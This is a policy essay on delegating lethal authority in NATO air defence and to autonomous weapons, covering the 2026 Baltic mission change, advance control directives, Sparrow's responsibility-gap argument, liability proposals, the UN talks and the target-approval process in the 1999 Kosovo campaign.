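At the Ankara summit on 7–8 July, the allies announced that they had agreed to turn the Baltic air policing mission into an air defence mission. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, explained that air policing was meant for peacetime, when fighters respond to incidents by escorting the intruder. Under the new mandate, pilots may destroy drones and other threatening objects, according to NV's *NATO authorizes Baltic fighter jets to shoot down drones and aerial threats*. Digi24 adds that they no longer need political consultation first.

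According to Großwald, authority to fire now passes from SACEUR through NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, to the pilot. Governments can still attach national caveats to their own jets. So Natoaktual overstated the June proposal, but its description is close to what Baltic leaders announced a month later.

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* mentions neither SACEUR's powers nor the new mission. NATO's list of key summit announcements (2026) includes more than $40 billion for counter-drone capabilities over five years, but nothing about who may fire. According to ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the main difference lay in the authorities given to SACEUR and the pilots, and that he could not discuss them.

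It is also unclear whether the allies approved the wider powers over assets and alert levels for the whole alliance, though the Lithuanian defence ministry's account suggests that they approved at least some of these powers. Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports the ministry as saying that the mission changed in August and that NATO could now send air defences more flexibly and quickly to where they were most needed. The fighters now belong to a larger system that includes ground-based weapons and sensors.

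### How much difference did the change make?

In some cases, pilots could already fire without asking a national government. On 19 May, seven weeks before the summit, Grynkewich said the authorities for that day's shoot-down over Estonia were "delegated down to the lowest tactical level". In September 2025, Cavo Dragone had said that the decision might rest with the pilot or go up to SACEUR, depending on the threat. Defense One (2025) reported that some countries still needed political approval. The summit probably made this permission, which had varied by country and by case, the normal rule for the Baltic mission.

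There is little public evidence that the old rules prevented a necessary shot. According to Euronews, NATO officials said national caveats had not been a problem when nearly 20 drones crossed the border in September 2025.

The first shoot-down over Lithuania under the new mandate was not especially quick either. Italian Eurofighters shot down a drone on 15 September 2026 after it had spent roughly half an hour in Lithuanian airspace, according to ERR News' *Estonian minister* (2026). That is long enough to consult a capital several times. The public accounts do not explain the delay, but some possible causes would remain even if commanders had more authority. The crews may have had trouble finding the drone, or may have waited until it was away from houses. Grynkewich himself has said that commanders must consider what lies beneath a drone and what it threatens before shooting it down.

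Großwald argues that the change transfers risk, so that NATO's military command, not a national government, would now be responsible for a misidentification over Vilnius. The public might see it that way. But the allied governments agreed to the mandate, and the state that lent the jet keeps full command of its pilot, so they would still have to explain their part in the mistake.

For autonomous weapons, the power to move assets could matter more than the power to order a shot. Suppose a government lends a battery to protect a stretch of coast with hardly any civilian flights. If SACEUR then moves it next to a busy regional airport without asking, the battery is much more likely to encounter a civilian aircraft, which is a greater risk than the government accepted. The press accounts of the proposal do not mention autonomous mode, so a government worried about this would have to put a caveat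 on the battery's location as well as on the weapon itself.

### From the commander to the machine

Giving a commander authority to fire without asking a minister does not also authorize a machine to fire without the commander's approval. In the time budget above, an operator still has 66 seconds to decide about a single fast drone, enough to look at a screen and press a button. The case for autonomous mode therefore depends on large numbers of drones, very short ranges or the loss of radio contact.

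All three are likely in a Russian attack on land, which the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is meant to prevent. The US Army's command in Europe presented the plan in July 2025 as a "deterrence line" that would connect allied sensors, launchers and data, starting in the Baltic states. In January 2026 Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at NATO's land command, described to the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* a largely automated zone along the borders with Russia and Belarus. Sensors and uncrewed systems there would slow an attacker before the main fighting began. Lowin said humans would remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

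A planner could keep that promise in two ways. A person could approve each attack, which would require many operators and radio links that work despite enemy jamming. Or a person could approve in advance the conditions under which the machines attack, which is advance delegation to an autonomous weapon. Governments that join the initiative should ask which the planners mean, because the equipment might look the same in both cases.

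Britain has reportedly debated dropping the rule that humans always choose targets. Its published policy is already less strict than that rule sounds. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for human involvement that suits the context, and accepts that people can sometimes provide it by setting a system's limits beforehand. The Royal Navy also uses the autonomous Phalanx gun against missiles.

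Dropping the rule would therefore matter most for weapons that search for people or vehicles on land. It could also complicate allied command, because a British unit might be free to let its weapons search for targets while the neighbouring contingent's government required a human decision for each attack. The allied commander would then face the kind of differences between national rules that Grynkewich's proposals were supposed to reduce.

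### Setting limits on a permission

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposes recording such permissions in an advance control directive. The term is named after the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would authorise a system's actions before deployment, for situations that develop too fast for human decisions or last too long for anyone to keep concentrating. The commander could then give those decisions the careful thought that accountability requires, because there is time for it before an attack.

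One weakness of the medical comparison is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander accepts them on behalf of pilots and townspeople who have no say. This is a good reason for governments to set the outer limits of a directive and let commanders tighten but not loosen them.

A permission can have limits of several kinds. In the border example, they might look like this:

| Limit | Possible wording |
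|---|---|
| Area | Within 10 km of the border, except near the local airfield |
| Time | From 22:00 to 05:00, while state C keeps the strip closed to civilian flights |
| Target type | Uncrewed aircraft faster than 300 km/h; a person must confirm anything slower |
| Expiry | After seven nights, or as soon as anyone updates the software |
| Recall | The commander, state A or state C can withdraw permission at any moment |

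The time limit determines when the battery may operate autonomously on a given night, while the expiry date ends the whole permission unless someone renews it. The permission also expires after a software update because the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not.

Recall is the hardest to guarantee. If the battery must leave autonomous mode whenever it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy can disable the defence by jamming the link, but if it may carry on, nobody can recall it. A compromise would be to let it continue after the link fails, but only for a few minutes or only against fast targets.

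Poland gave human pilots a very narrow permission of this kind on 17 September 2026. Its operational commander authorised F-16 crews to shoot down a fast object if it crossed the border from Ukraine. The object, a jet drone, came down 4 km short of the border, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). At 500 km/h it would have crossed about 29 seconds later, so a commander who waited for the crossing before deciding would have lost that time.

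The Polish order applied to one drone and one line on the map, and it had no further use once the drone crashed. It is a good model for a single threat that the defenders can see coming, but it would not work for a swarm that appears on radar a few kilometres away, because nobody could write a separate order for each drone.

### What happened when presidents delegated nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States delegated authority in advance over much more dangerous weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers feared that a Soviet attack could kill him or cut his communications before he could order a response. In 1956 he approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons in air defence, where interceptors would fire nuclear rockets at Soviet bombers. In 1957 he extended this authority to other uses, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had detailed instructions. They could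 act only if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president. Officers would have made the final decision, so this was delegation to people and not to autonomous weapons.

The arrangement limited who could act, in what circumstances and, for air defence, against what targets. But it had no expiry date and passed from one president to the next. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless renewed the authority in 1964.

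In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions for an attack in which the president died or went missing, and he approved the change. The old instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. It is hard to believe that any president weighing each case separately would have chosen that response.

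### Does anyone revisit the permission?

Critics object that advance delegation replaces many separate decisions with one general decision that nobody then reconsiders. The nuclear case supports them, since a reckless instruction remained in force until shortly before Johnson left office.

NATO's plans also provide some support for this view. Grynkewich told the US Senate in March 2026 that the alliance was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that SACEUR had broad authorities under defence plans the allies activated on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. She thought the shoot-downs over Poland more than three years later demonstrated those authorities.

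The allies reconsidered their arrangements in 2026, so the objection is too strong if it means that such arrangements are never reviewed. But they did so because drones were getting through, and the result was more freedom to fire. A mistaken shoot-down might similarly lead them to consider being more cautious, if they learned of the mistake and did not treat it as an unavoidable accident.

The council's public response to the incidents shows little sign of that kind of examination. After a meeting on 12 August 2026 about airspace violations in Poland and Romania, NATO (2026) announced that the allies had commended the swift actions of NATO and national authorities and held Russia fully responsible. Praise for a quick response does not show whether the forces identified their targets correctly, though the ambassadors may have asked harder questions in private.

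An expiry date is especially important because the council decides by consensus. A single ally can keep an open-ended permission in force, since all 32 governments must agree to withdraw it. If the permission expires instead, renewing it requires the agreement of all 32, so any ally can end it by refusing. Supporters of advance delegation will reply that one government could then switch off an air defence in the middle of an attack. The council could reduce that danger by having a stricter permission replace the expired one, under which the battery could still fire but a person would have to confirm each target.

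An expiry date is useful only if someone examines the record before renewing the permission. At the error rate assumed earlier for the battery, the chance of at least one mistake over seven nights is about 13 per cent. If the governments renew the same permission every week, the risk over a season is the same as if they had set no expiry date. They would need to check how often the battery had nearly fired at the wrong object, and close the airspace or change the settings if this had happened too often.

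Supporters have a better argument than urgency, which is that a general decision can be more careful than a specific one because officials have weeks to read test results and consult lawyers. A minister called at three in the morning has five minutes and only what the caller tells her. Advance delegation may give governments more influence over the risk to civilians than a series of rushed phone calls, if they know what they are approving and must renew their approval regularly.

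### The view's answer in the border example

On this view, the council was right to give permission before the drones came, but made it too broad. The permission covered every uncrewed aircraft in the strip, fast or slow, so the battery could fire within seconds even when there was much more time to decide.

If the light aircraft was flying at about 180 km/h and the nearest town was 30 km away, the crew would have had seven and a half minutes after identifying it by radar. They could have called state C's air traffic controllers, tried to reach the pilot by radio or asked for a jet to take a look. The argument from speed did not justify skipping those steps for a single slow object.

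The governments in the council would therefore have to explain why they did not distinguish between fast and slow targets, and say whether they had set an expiry date. The commander from state B would have to explain why the battery was in autonomous mode on a night when the crew could have handled the traffic, and it would not be enough to say that the rules allowed it.

The commander would have a much stronger defence if twenty attack drones had crossed the border at the same time as the light aircraft, because the crew could not have checked every object before the first drones reached the town. An inquiry would then have to focus on why state C had left the strip open to civilian flights.

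## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Suppose an inquiry into the border shooting, which killed two people, clears everyone. It finds that the council set sensible limits, the commander kept within them, the crew had no time to check the aircraft, and the supplier had run every test then known. Some philosophers expect autonomous weapons to produce cases like this, in which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and consider this a reason not to use them.

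### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow published the best-known version in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline:

1. A force may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users can neither control nor predict.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the programmer for those choices.
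4. It is unfair to blame the commander, for the same reason.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

The first premise comes from the ethics of war. Sparrow thinks an army owes it to the people it kills, even its enemies, to have someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

He accepts that careless programmers deserve blame, but gives careful ones two defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, in which case the buyer took the risk. Or the weapon may have kept learning after it left them, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

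Sparrow accepts that armies can hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, as they already do, or when a guided missile strikes a target that a person selected. But he argues that the more a weapon's choices are its own, the less the officer's order explains them, and the less fair it is to blame the officer.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the words "sufficiently autonomous". As Schieman explains in *The Soldier's Share*, Sparrow was thinking of future machines with internal states roughly like beliefs, values and possibly desires. Neither the Phalanx gun nor the battery in the border example has any of these. Sparrow's weapon must also fall within a narrow range, independent enough that people no longer answer for it but not so much like a person that it can answer for itself. He compares it to a child soldier.

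A weaker version of the argument applies to weapons that exist now. It requires only a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, not a machine with beliefs. It is easier to defend but covers fewer deaths, because it doesn't excuse anyone who knew the weapon's error rate and ignored it.

### What could it mean to hold a machine responsible?

Holding a machine responsible could mean blaming it, punishing it, correcting it or taking it out of service.

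Blame presupposes that the wrongdoer could have understood why the act was wrong. The battery could not understand even that a pilot existed. Nor can a machine be punished, because it has nothing to lose. Engineers can change the software's behaviour by giving it a lower score for each wrong target during training, but the families of the dead would be unlikely to consider that justice.

Correcting software works, and in one respect it works better than correcting soldiers, because a single update can fix every copy. But it can also destroy evidence. If engineers retrain the software before investigators have copied the version that fired, nobody can rerun that version to find out why it misidentified a light aircraft as a drone.

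Taking the battery out of service protects the next light aircraft but leaves the town without that defence, so someone has to weigh the two risks and give the order. People correct and withdraw equipment, and those people can be asked to explain themselves.

Schieman agrees that a machine deserves neither praise nor blame, but thinks this makes it a tool, however sophisticated. He borrows the philosopher Heather Roff's distinction between governing oneself and having the power to act on someone else's behalf. Autonomous weapons have only the second, so Schieman, like Filler, leaves responsibility with whoever delegates that power.

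He also thinks Sparrow's test for autonomy is too strict. Sparrow says that when an agent's acts stem from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for them. But soldiers kill for the ends of a political community, so by that standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. Soldiers have always shared responsibility for killing with those who sent them.

### The maker's immunity

Sparrow asks whether it would be fair to blame the programmer. American courts consider the narrower question of whether victims can sue the company, and they often rule that victims cannot.

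The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a crewed helicopter. David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
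- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not

The court reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, which are for the government to make.

The first condition is hard to apply to software that learns from data. A government can require the battery to recognise 99 per cent of drones, but it cannot specify every pattern the software will learn in training. The supplier would argue that the accuracy requirement was precise enough, and the families would argue that nobody approved the flaw that killed their relatives. The duty to warn also covers only known dangers, so a supplier that never tested the battery on light aircraft would have nothing to disclose, which is why a careful buyer would require those tests in the contract.

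American law also bars victims from suing over combat activities in wartime. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992 because of this wartime bar.

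These are American rules about damages. They would not necessarily bind a court in another allied country, and they do not stop a government from cancelling a contract or a legislature from questioning the company's executives.

Suppliers can also try to restrict what their customers do. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company setting limits on military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

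In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither court ruled on who is liable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

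The dispute still bears on Sparrow's argument. A government that insists on deciding how to use a model cannot easily blame the supplier for that use. Once a supplier has said publicly that its product is too unreliable for a task, officials who use it for that task anyway cannot call the resulting error unforeseeable.

### Is it blameworthy to order a risky weapon into use?

Many of Sparrow's critics say he looks for blame in the wrong place, because the commander decides whether to use the weapon, even if the commander doesn't control which object it attacks.

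Schieman illustrates this with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had recruited him despite a criminal record, and before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him armed, and would have been even if he had never killed anyone.

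Schieman applies the same reasoning to Captor, an American naval mine of the 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could have mistaken a civilian ship for a submarine, so he, like Miller, holds the navy responsible for where and when it laid the mines.

But Green's superiors had repeated warnings. His case supports blaming a commander who knows that the battery confuses light aircraft with drones, but gives much weaker support for blaming one who had no sign of the problem. Schieman accepts that blaming commanders may be unfair to them and answers "so much the worse for fairness", because they are uniquely able to set the conditions for lawful killing. That is a reason to hold commanders to a high standard, but it gives up the requirement of fairness on which Sparrow's argument rests.

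The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replies more convincingly that a commander can control the probability of an outcome without controlling the outcome itself. Leaving the battery in autonomous mode creates a calculable chance of a mistaken attack, and switching that mode off removes it. The commander is therefore responsible for taking the risk, much as a drunk driver is responsible for driving drunk whether or not anyone steps into the road.

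Sparrow could answer that this explains blame for the risk but not for the death. If two commanders take the same risk and only one battery shoots down an aircraft, they have behaved equally badly, yet only one has two deaths to account for. The same is true of drunk drivers, but few people conclude that nobody is responsible when a drunk driver kills someone.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander was right to take the risk. In the earlier case of twenty attack drones arriving at once, autonomous mode might have been the least dangerous choice for civilians overall. If so, the pilot and passenger died even though nobody did wrong. Conventional weapons also cause deaths like these, so the gap in responsibility is not unique to autonomous weapons, although autonomous weapons could make it more common.

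An alliance is more likely to face a different problem, in which a dozen officials in three countries may each have made a small mistake, none serious enough to punish. Many people are then slightly to blame, which looks much the same to the victims' families as no one being responsible. Schieman finds the prospect of many people sharing the blame scarier than a world in which nobody is accountable.

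### Prohibitions and limits

If some weapons make responsibility impossible, one remedy is to ban them. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC asks states to negotiate a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

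Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate, within one year, a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. One of their reasons was the erosion of accountability.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would directly address the weaker version of Sparrow's argument by removing weapons whose mistakes nobody can foresee. But it is hard to say how unpredictable a weapon must be to fall under the ban. The battery, for instance, is predictable over a season but not on any given night. A ban on targeting people would not clearly cover the battery either, because its users aim it at uncrewed aircraft. Limits on area, time and type of target would do more to protect the people in the light aircraft.

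Schieman doubts that a ban would work, because commercial products such as self-driving cars are pushing the technology forward. But a treaty can forbid a use without stopping the underlying research. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, when lasers were already common in industry and medicine.

### Payment without fault

Another remedy is to make the state pay without looking for someone to blame. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof calls such harms "war torts", by analogy with tort law, under which people can claim compensation for injuries without proving a crime. In her 2022 article "War Torts", she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful.

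Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, explains that existing law falls short because the relevant rules on attacks contain an element of fault. A state breaks them if its forces had no honest and reasonable belief that the target was lawful, or failed to take proper care. If the weapon errs even though the planning was sound and nobody could have known of a malfunction, the state has broken no rule and owes no reparation. Mauri calls this a "false positive" and regards it as the only real responsibility gap.

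Courts could narrow the gap by requiring states to take more care. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible after a school shooting because the authorities should have confiscated the gunman's weapon as a precaution, even though they had no reason to expect an immediate attack. Mauri thinks judges could treat autonomous weapons similarly, but notes that the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not accept the jurisdiction of such bodies. He also worries about stretching rules that are already fragile.

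He therefore prefers a new treaty, modelled on the 1972 convention on damage by space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. If the satellite hits another satellite, the victim must prove fault, because both owners chose a dangerous activity. People under a flight path and the people in the light aircraft made no such choice.

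Mauri's treaty would keep the ordinary rules for careless or deliberate attacks and add liability without fault for false positives. It would also require testing and prevention, and let victims bring claims themselves, for example before a claims commission. Under the space convention, only states can use the claims procedure.

Liability without fault can also make states more careful. Suppose each mistaken shoot-down costs €10 million in compensation. With two light aircraft a night and an error rate of 1 in 100, the expected cost is €200,000 a night. If closing the strip to civilian flights costs €100,000, the state saves money by closing it. Under a fault-based rule, the state might pay no compensation, so it would have less reason to close the strip.

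Critics might object that rich states could buy permission to kill. Mauri answers that a state that neglected its duties of care would still be subject to the ordinary rules on wrongful acts. A more serious problem, which he acknowledges, is that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons are the least likely to sign. The precedent is also weak. After a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada had claimed and did not expressly accept liability.

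Payment also addresses only part of Sparrow's concern. A family may be paid without ever learning why the battery fired, so a compensation scheme would need a duty to investigate and explain.

### The talks in 2026

The experts' report of September 2026 gave supporters of a treaty a starting point. It contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. According to the United Nations transcript, the experts recommended that the November review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, but it still wanted to base negotiations on the text.

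In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The Straits Times reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The opponents were isolated, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the Geneva conference makes decisions by consensus.

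That gave any one government a veto. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The wording then weakened over the week. Løvold (2026) followed the drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but press reports match his account on the main points of the outcome.

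| Stage | What the text asked states to do |
|---|---|
| The experts' mandate from 2023 | Consider and formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| Proposal early in the conference week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
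| Final decision, Saturday morning | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts are to report back in 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might view it less favorably. States have moved from discussing elements of an instrument under the 2023 mandate to drafting one, but this is a small gain compared with what most of them wanted.

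Russia gave its reasons in September. It still held that existing law was enough and added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

The argument that autonomous weapons may make fewer mistakes than soldiers deserves an answer, because if it is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. It is a better argument against a general ban than against limits on where and when states use the weapons. The argument that existing law is sufficient is weaker because, if Mauri is right, that law gives victims no claim against the state when an error is no one's fault.

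The allies were divided. Belgium was among seven states that had proposed negotiations on binding rules, while EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Turkey and the United States resisted them. According to Stanciuc, France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". If some allies later accept binding limits and others don't, their forces will serve side by side under different law, and governments will probably handle the difference through national caveats.

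### The view's answer in the border example

Sparrow's original argument does not fit the border shooting well, because the battery had no goals of its own and its software applied criteria that people had chosen or accepted. The weaker version fits only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake.

There is no responsibility gap if tests had revealed the battery's error rate, because someone knew the risk and accepted it. If nobody had tested the battery on light aircraft, the gap is still doubtful, because someone should have expected small planes near a border.

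The responsibility gap is real if the supplier and state A tested the battery thoroughly on light aircraft and found no problem, and the software failed because of a combination of weather, radar and flight path that no one had reason to examine. It would then be unfair to dismiss the commander or prosecute the operator merely because the families want someone to blame.

Under a scheme like Mauri's, the families would receive compensation without having to prove fault. The space convention is a possible model for dividing the cost among allies. It covers both the state that launches an object and the state whose territory it is launched from, and makes them jointly liable if they launch together. By analogy, the families could claim the full amount from state A, which supplied the battery and crew, or from state C, where the battery was deployed, and the two governments could settle their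 shares afterwards. State B's share would depend on whether its officer had acted for state B or for the alliance.

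## Does approval by a council change what is struck?

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. This is a good test of whether political approval changes what a force strikes, because several commanders later said what they would have bombed if governments had let them. The allies used no autonomous weapons, so the campaign is not evidence of how such weapons behave.

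### From five phases to fifty targets

William Cohen, the US defense secretary, and General Henry Shelton, the country's most senior officer, described the original plan in a report to Congress (Cohen and Shelton, 2000). Aircraft would first deploy to Europe (phase 0). They would then gain control of the air over Kosovo and weaken air defences across Yugoslavia (phase 1), attack forces in Kosovo and those supporting them from southern Serbia (phase 2), and attack important military and security targets throughout Yugoslavia (phase 3). Finally, they would redeploy (phase 4).

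On 30 January 1999 the council authorised NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes. He could start, suspend or end them and decide their scale, as long as he consulted the ambassadors closely. The governments had therefore agreed to the use of force more than seven weeks before the first attack on 24 March.

When peace talks failed, SACEUR, the American general Wesley Clark, had his staff prepare a shorter, two-day strike option. The allies approved only about 50 targets before the war, most of them air defences, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. None was in downtown Belgrade, because the allies did not want to appear to be fighting the Yugoslav people.

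Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, did not give in after two days. NATO aircraft were soon attacking targets throughout Serbia, and at a summit on 23 April allied leaders added military industry, propaganda media and other strategic targets. By most accounts the council never formally approved phase 3, although the allies were by then bombing many of its targets. A limit on autonomous weapons that depended on a formal change of phase could become irrelevant in the same way.

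### How capitals came to approve targets

Under American doctrine, politicians give guidance and the commander chooses the targets. In 1999 governments also wanted to examine individual fixed targets, such as buildings and bridges, because they feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war and split the alliance. GAO describes reviews by the American president and defense secretary, by the North Atlantic Council and by some individual allies. Other accounts, including Clark's memoir *Waging Modern War* (2001), identify Britain and France as the allies that examined targets most closely.

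Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 (64 per cent) also needed approval from someone higher up. That further approval often took another two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting it when the war ended.

The governments gradually delegated more. Later in the campaign the commanding general could approve mobile targets, and fixed targets if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Cohen and Shelton report that higher political authorities kept the decision on certain categories, such as targets in downtown Belgrade, targets in Montenegro and those likely to cause heavy civilian damage. (Montenegro was part of Yugoslavia, but its government opposed Milošević.)

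The exception for mobile targets was large. NATO attacked about 7,600 aimpoints at fixed targets and just over 3,400 "flex" targets, which came up at short notice. NATO could not wait two weeks for approval to attack a tank that might drive away within the hour, so governments could influence such attacks only through general rules.

### What approval changed

Approval changed what was struck in the first weeks of the war. Senior commanders wanted to concentrate on Belgrade, and one told GAO that he would have immediately destroyed the Danube bridges and five or six headquarters in the city centre. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the US Senate much the same in October 1999. Pilots attacked air defences and barracks instead.

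But some of this restraint only delayed strikes. NATO missiles hit interior ministry buildings in central Belgrade on 3 April, ten days into the war, and the allies later bombed the power grid and the state broadcaster. Other targets may never have been struck. President Jacques Chirac claimed credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade, saying that France had opposed bombing them. GAO gives no count of outright refusals, so it is hard to say how many strikes the governments prevented and how many they only delayed.

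The council was not responsible for all of the restraint either. Washington also reviewed targets, and GAO does not say how much of the two-week delay each reviewer caused. The French defence ministry complained after the war that the United States had conducted some operations outside NATO's process. If an ally can use its most advanced weapons through its own chain of command, the council's approval process may not cover them, and the same could happen with autonomous weapons.

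Some political limits probably made attacks less accurate. To protect their crews, the allies at first kept aircraft above 15,000 feet, which made it harder to identify what was on the ground. They later lowered the minimum altitude over Kosovo so that crews could see mobile targets better and avoid hitting civilians. The governments wanted to avoid both allied and civilian deaths, but the original limit reduced the risk to crews while increasing the risk to civilians.

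### War by committee

American officers complained bitterly about this way of fighting, which critics called war by committee. Headquarters canceled some missions because of late objections, when the aircraft were already on their way. In one case, planners submitted several targets at an oil refinery that would have shut down if all of them had been hit, but they received approval for only some, so the refinery kept working. Pilots also took risks to bomb targets that were already damaged or had little military value.

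Some senior officials told GAO that the campaign lasted two or three times as long as it would have without these constraints. If they were right, it could have ended in about four to six weeks. Others thought that a heavier attack at the start would have caused less damage overall. If so, the approval process might have protected particular buildings in March but led to more destruction by June.

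These are serious claims, but nobody can test them. GAO interviewed more than 50 current or former military officers who had led parts of the operation, and reported what they believed. Their estimates also assume the alliance would have held together during a much harsher campaign. Some senior American officials doubted that the war would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months.

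The governments replied that without consent there would have been no campaign to speed up. Cohen and Shelton argue that the United States could not have fought alone, because it needed its allies' bases, airspace and political support. They also think that Milošević's best hope was to divide the alliance, and that consensus generally leads to sounder decisions. They were reporting officially on their own war and were always likely to praise the result, but their point about dependence is well founded. The Congressional Research Service (2000) counted 13 of the 19 allies as contributing aircraft (Cohen and Shelton count 14) and only eight as flying combat missions, but allies that flew none could still close their airfields.

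RAND's *Operation Allied Force* concludes that alliance politics made the operation possible but also made it slower and more constrained than the United States would have liked. GAO similarly suggests that the allies may have stayed united because they departed from American doctrine. The delays resulted partly from the need to keep 19 governments in the war.

### The Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three Chinese journalists, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. The crew thought they were bombing the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the armed forces. That building was about 300 metres away.

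George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position from three maps and picked the wrong building. The officer used a method that the US military teaches for finding distant objects on land, but the method gives only an approximate location and is unsuitable for aiming bombs.

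Staff then checked the coordinates against databases of places NATO must not bomb. The databases still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Part of the later review was circular, because it compared the target sheet's coordinates with a database into which an analyst had entered the same coordinates.

Officials discussed the target at three meetings at the CIA, and reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed that they had the right location, which was in fact the Chinese embassy's. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said that they considered whether the directorate was a lawful target, how it contributed to the war and how to limit harm to civilians. Officials even chose to attack at midnight so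 that nobody would be at a sports facility near the building they had misidentified.

More reviewers would have helped only if they had known or asked something different. Five people who each have an independent one-in-two chance of noticing an error will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time, but if they all rely on the same wrong database, they may all miss it every time.

One officer remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked location, and on 4 May he telephoned a military headquarters in Naples to say so. He did not know the building was on the target list. When he found out on 7 May, he called again, but the aircraft was already on its way and the people in Naples thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target. He did not suspect that it was an embassy. Other American officials had visited the embassy and knew where it was, but nobody consulted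 them.

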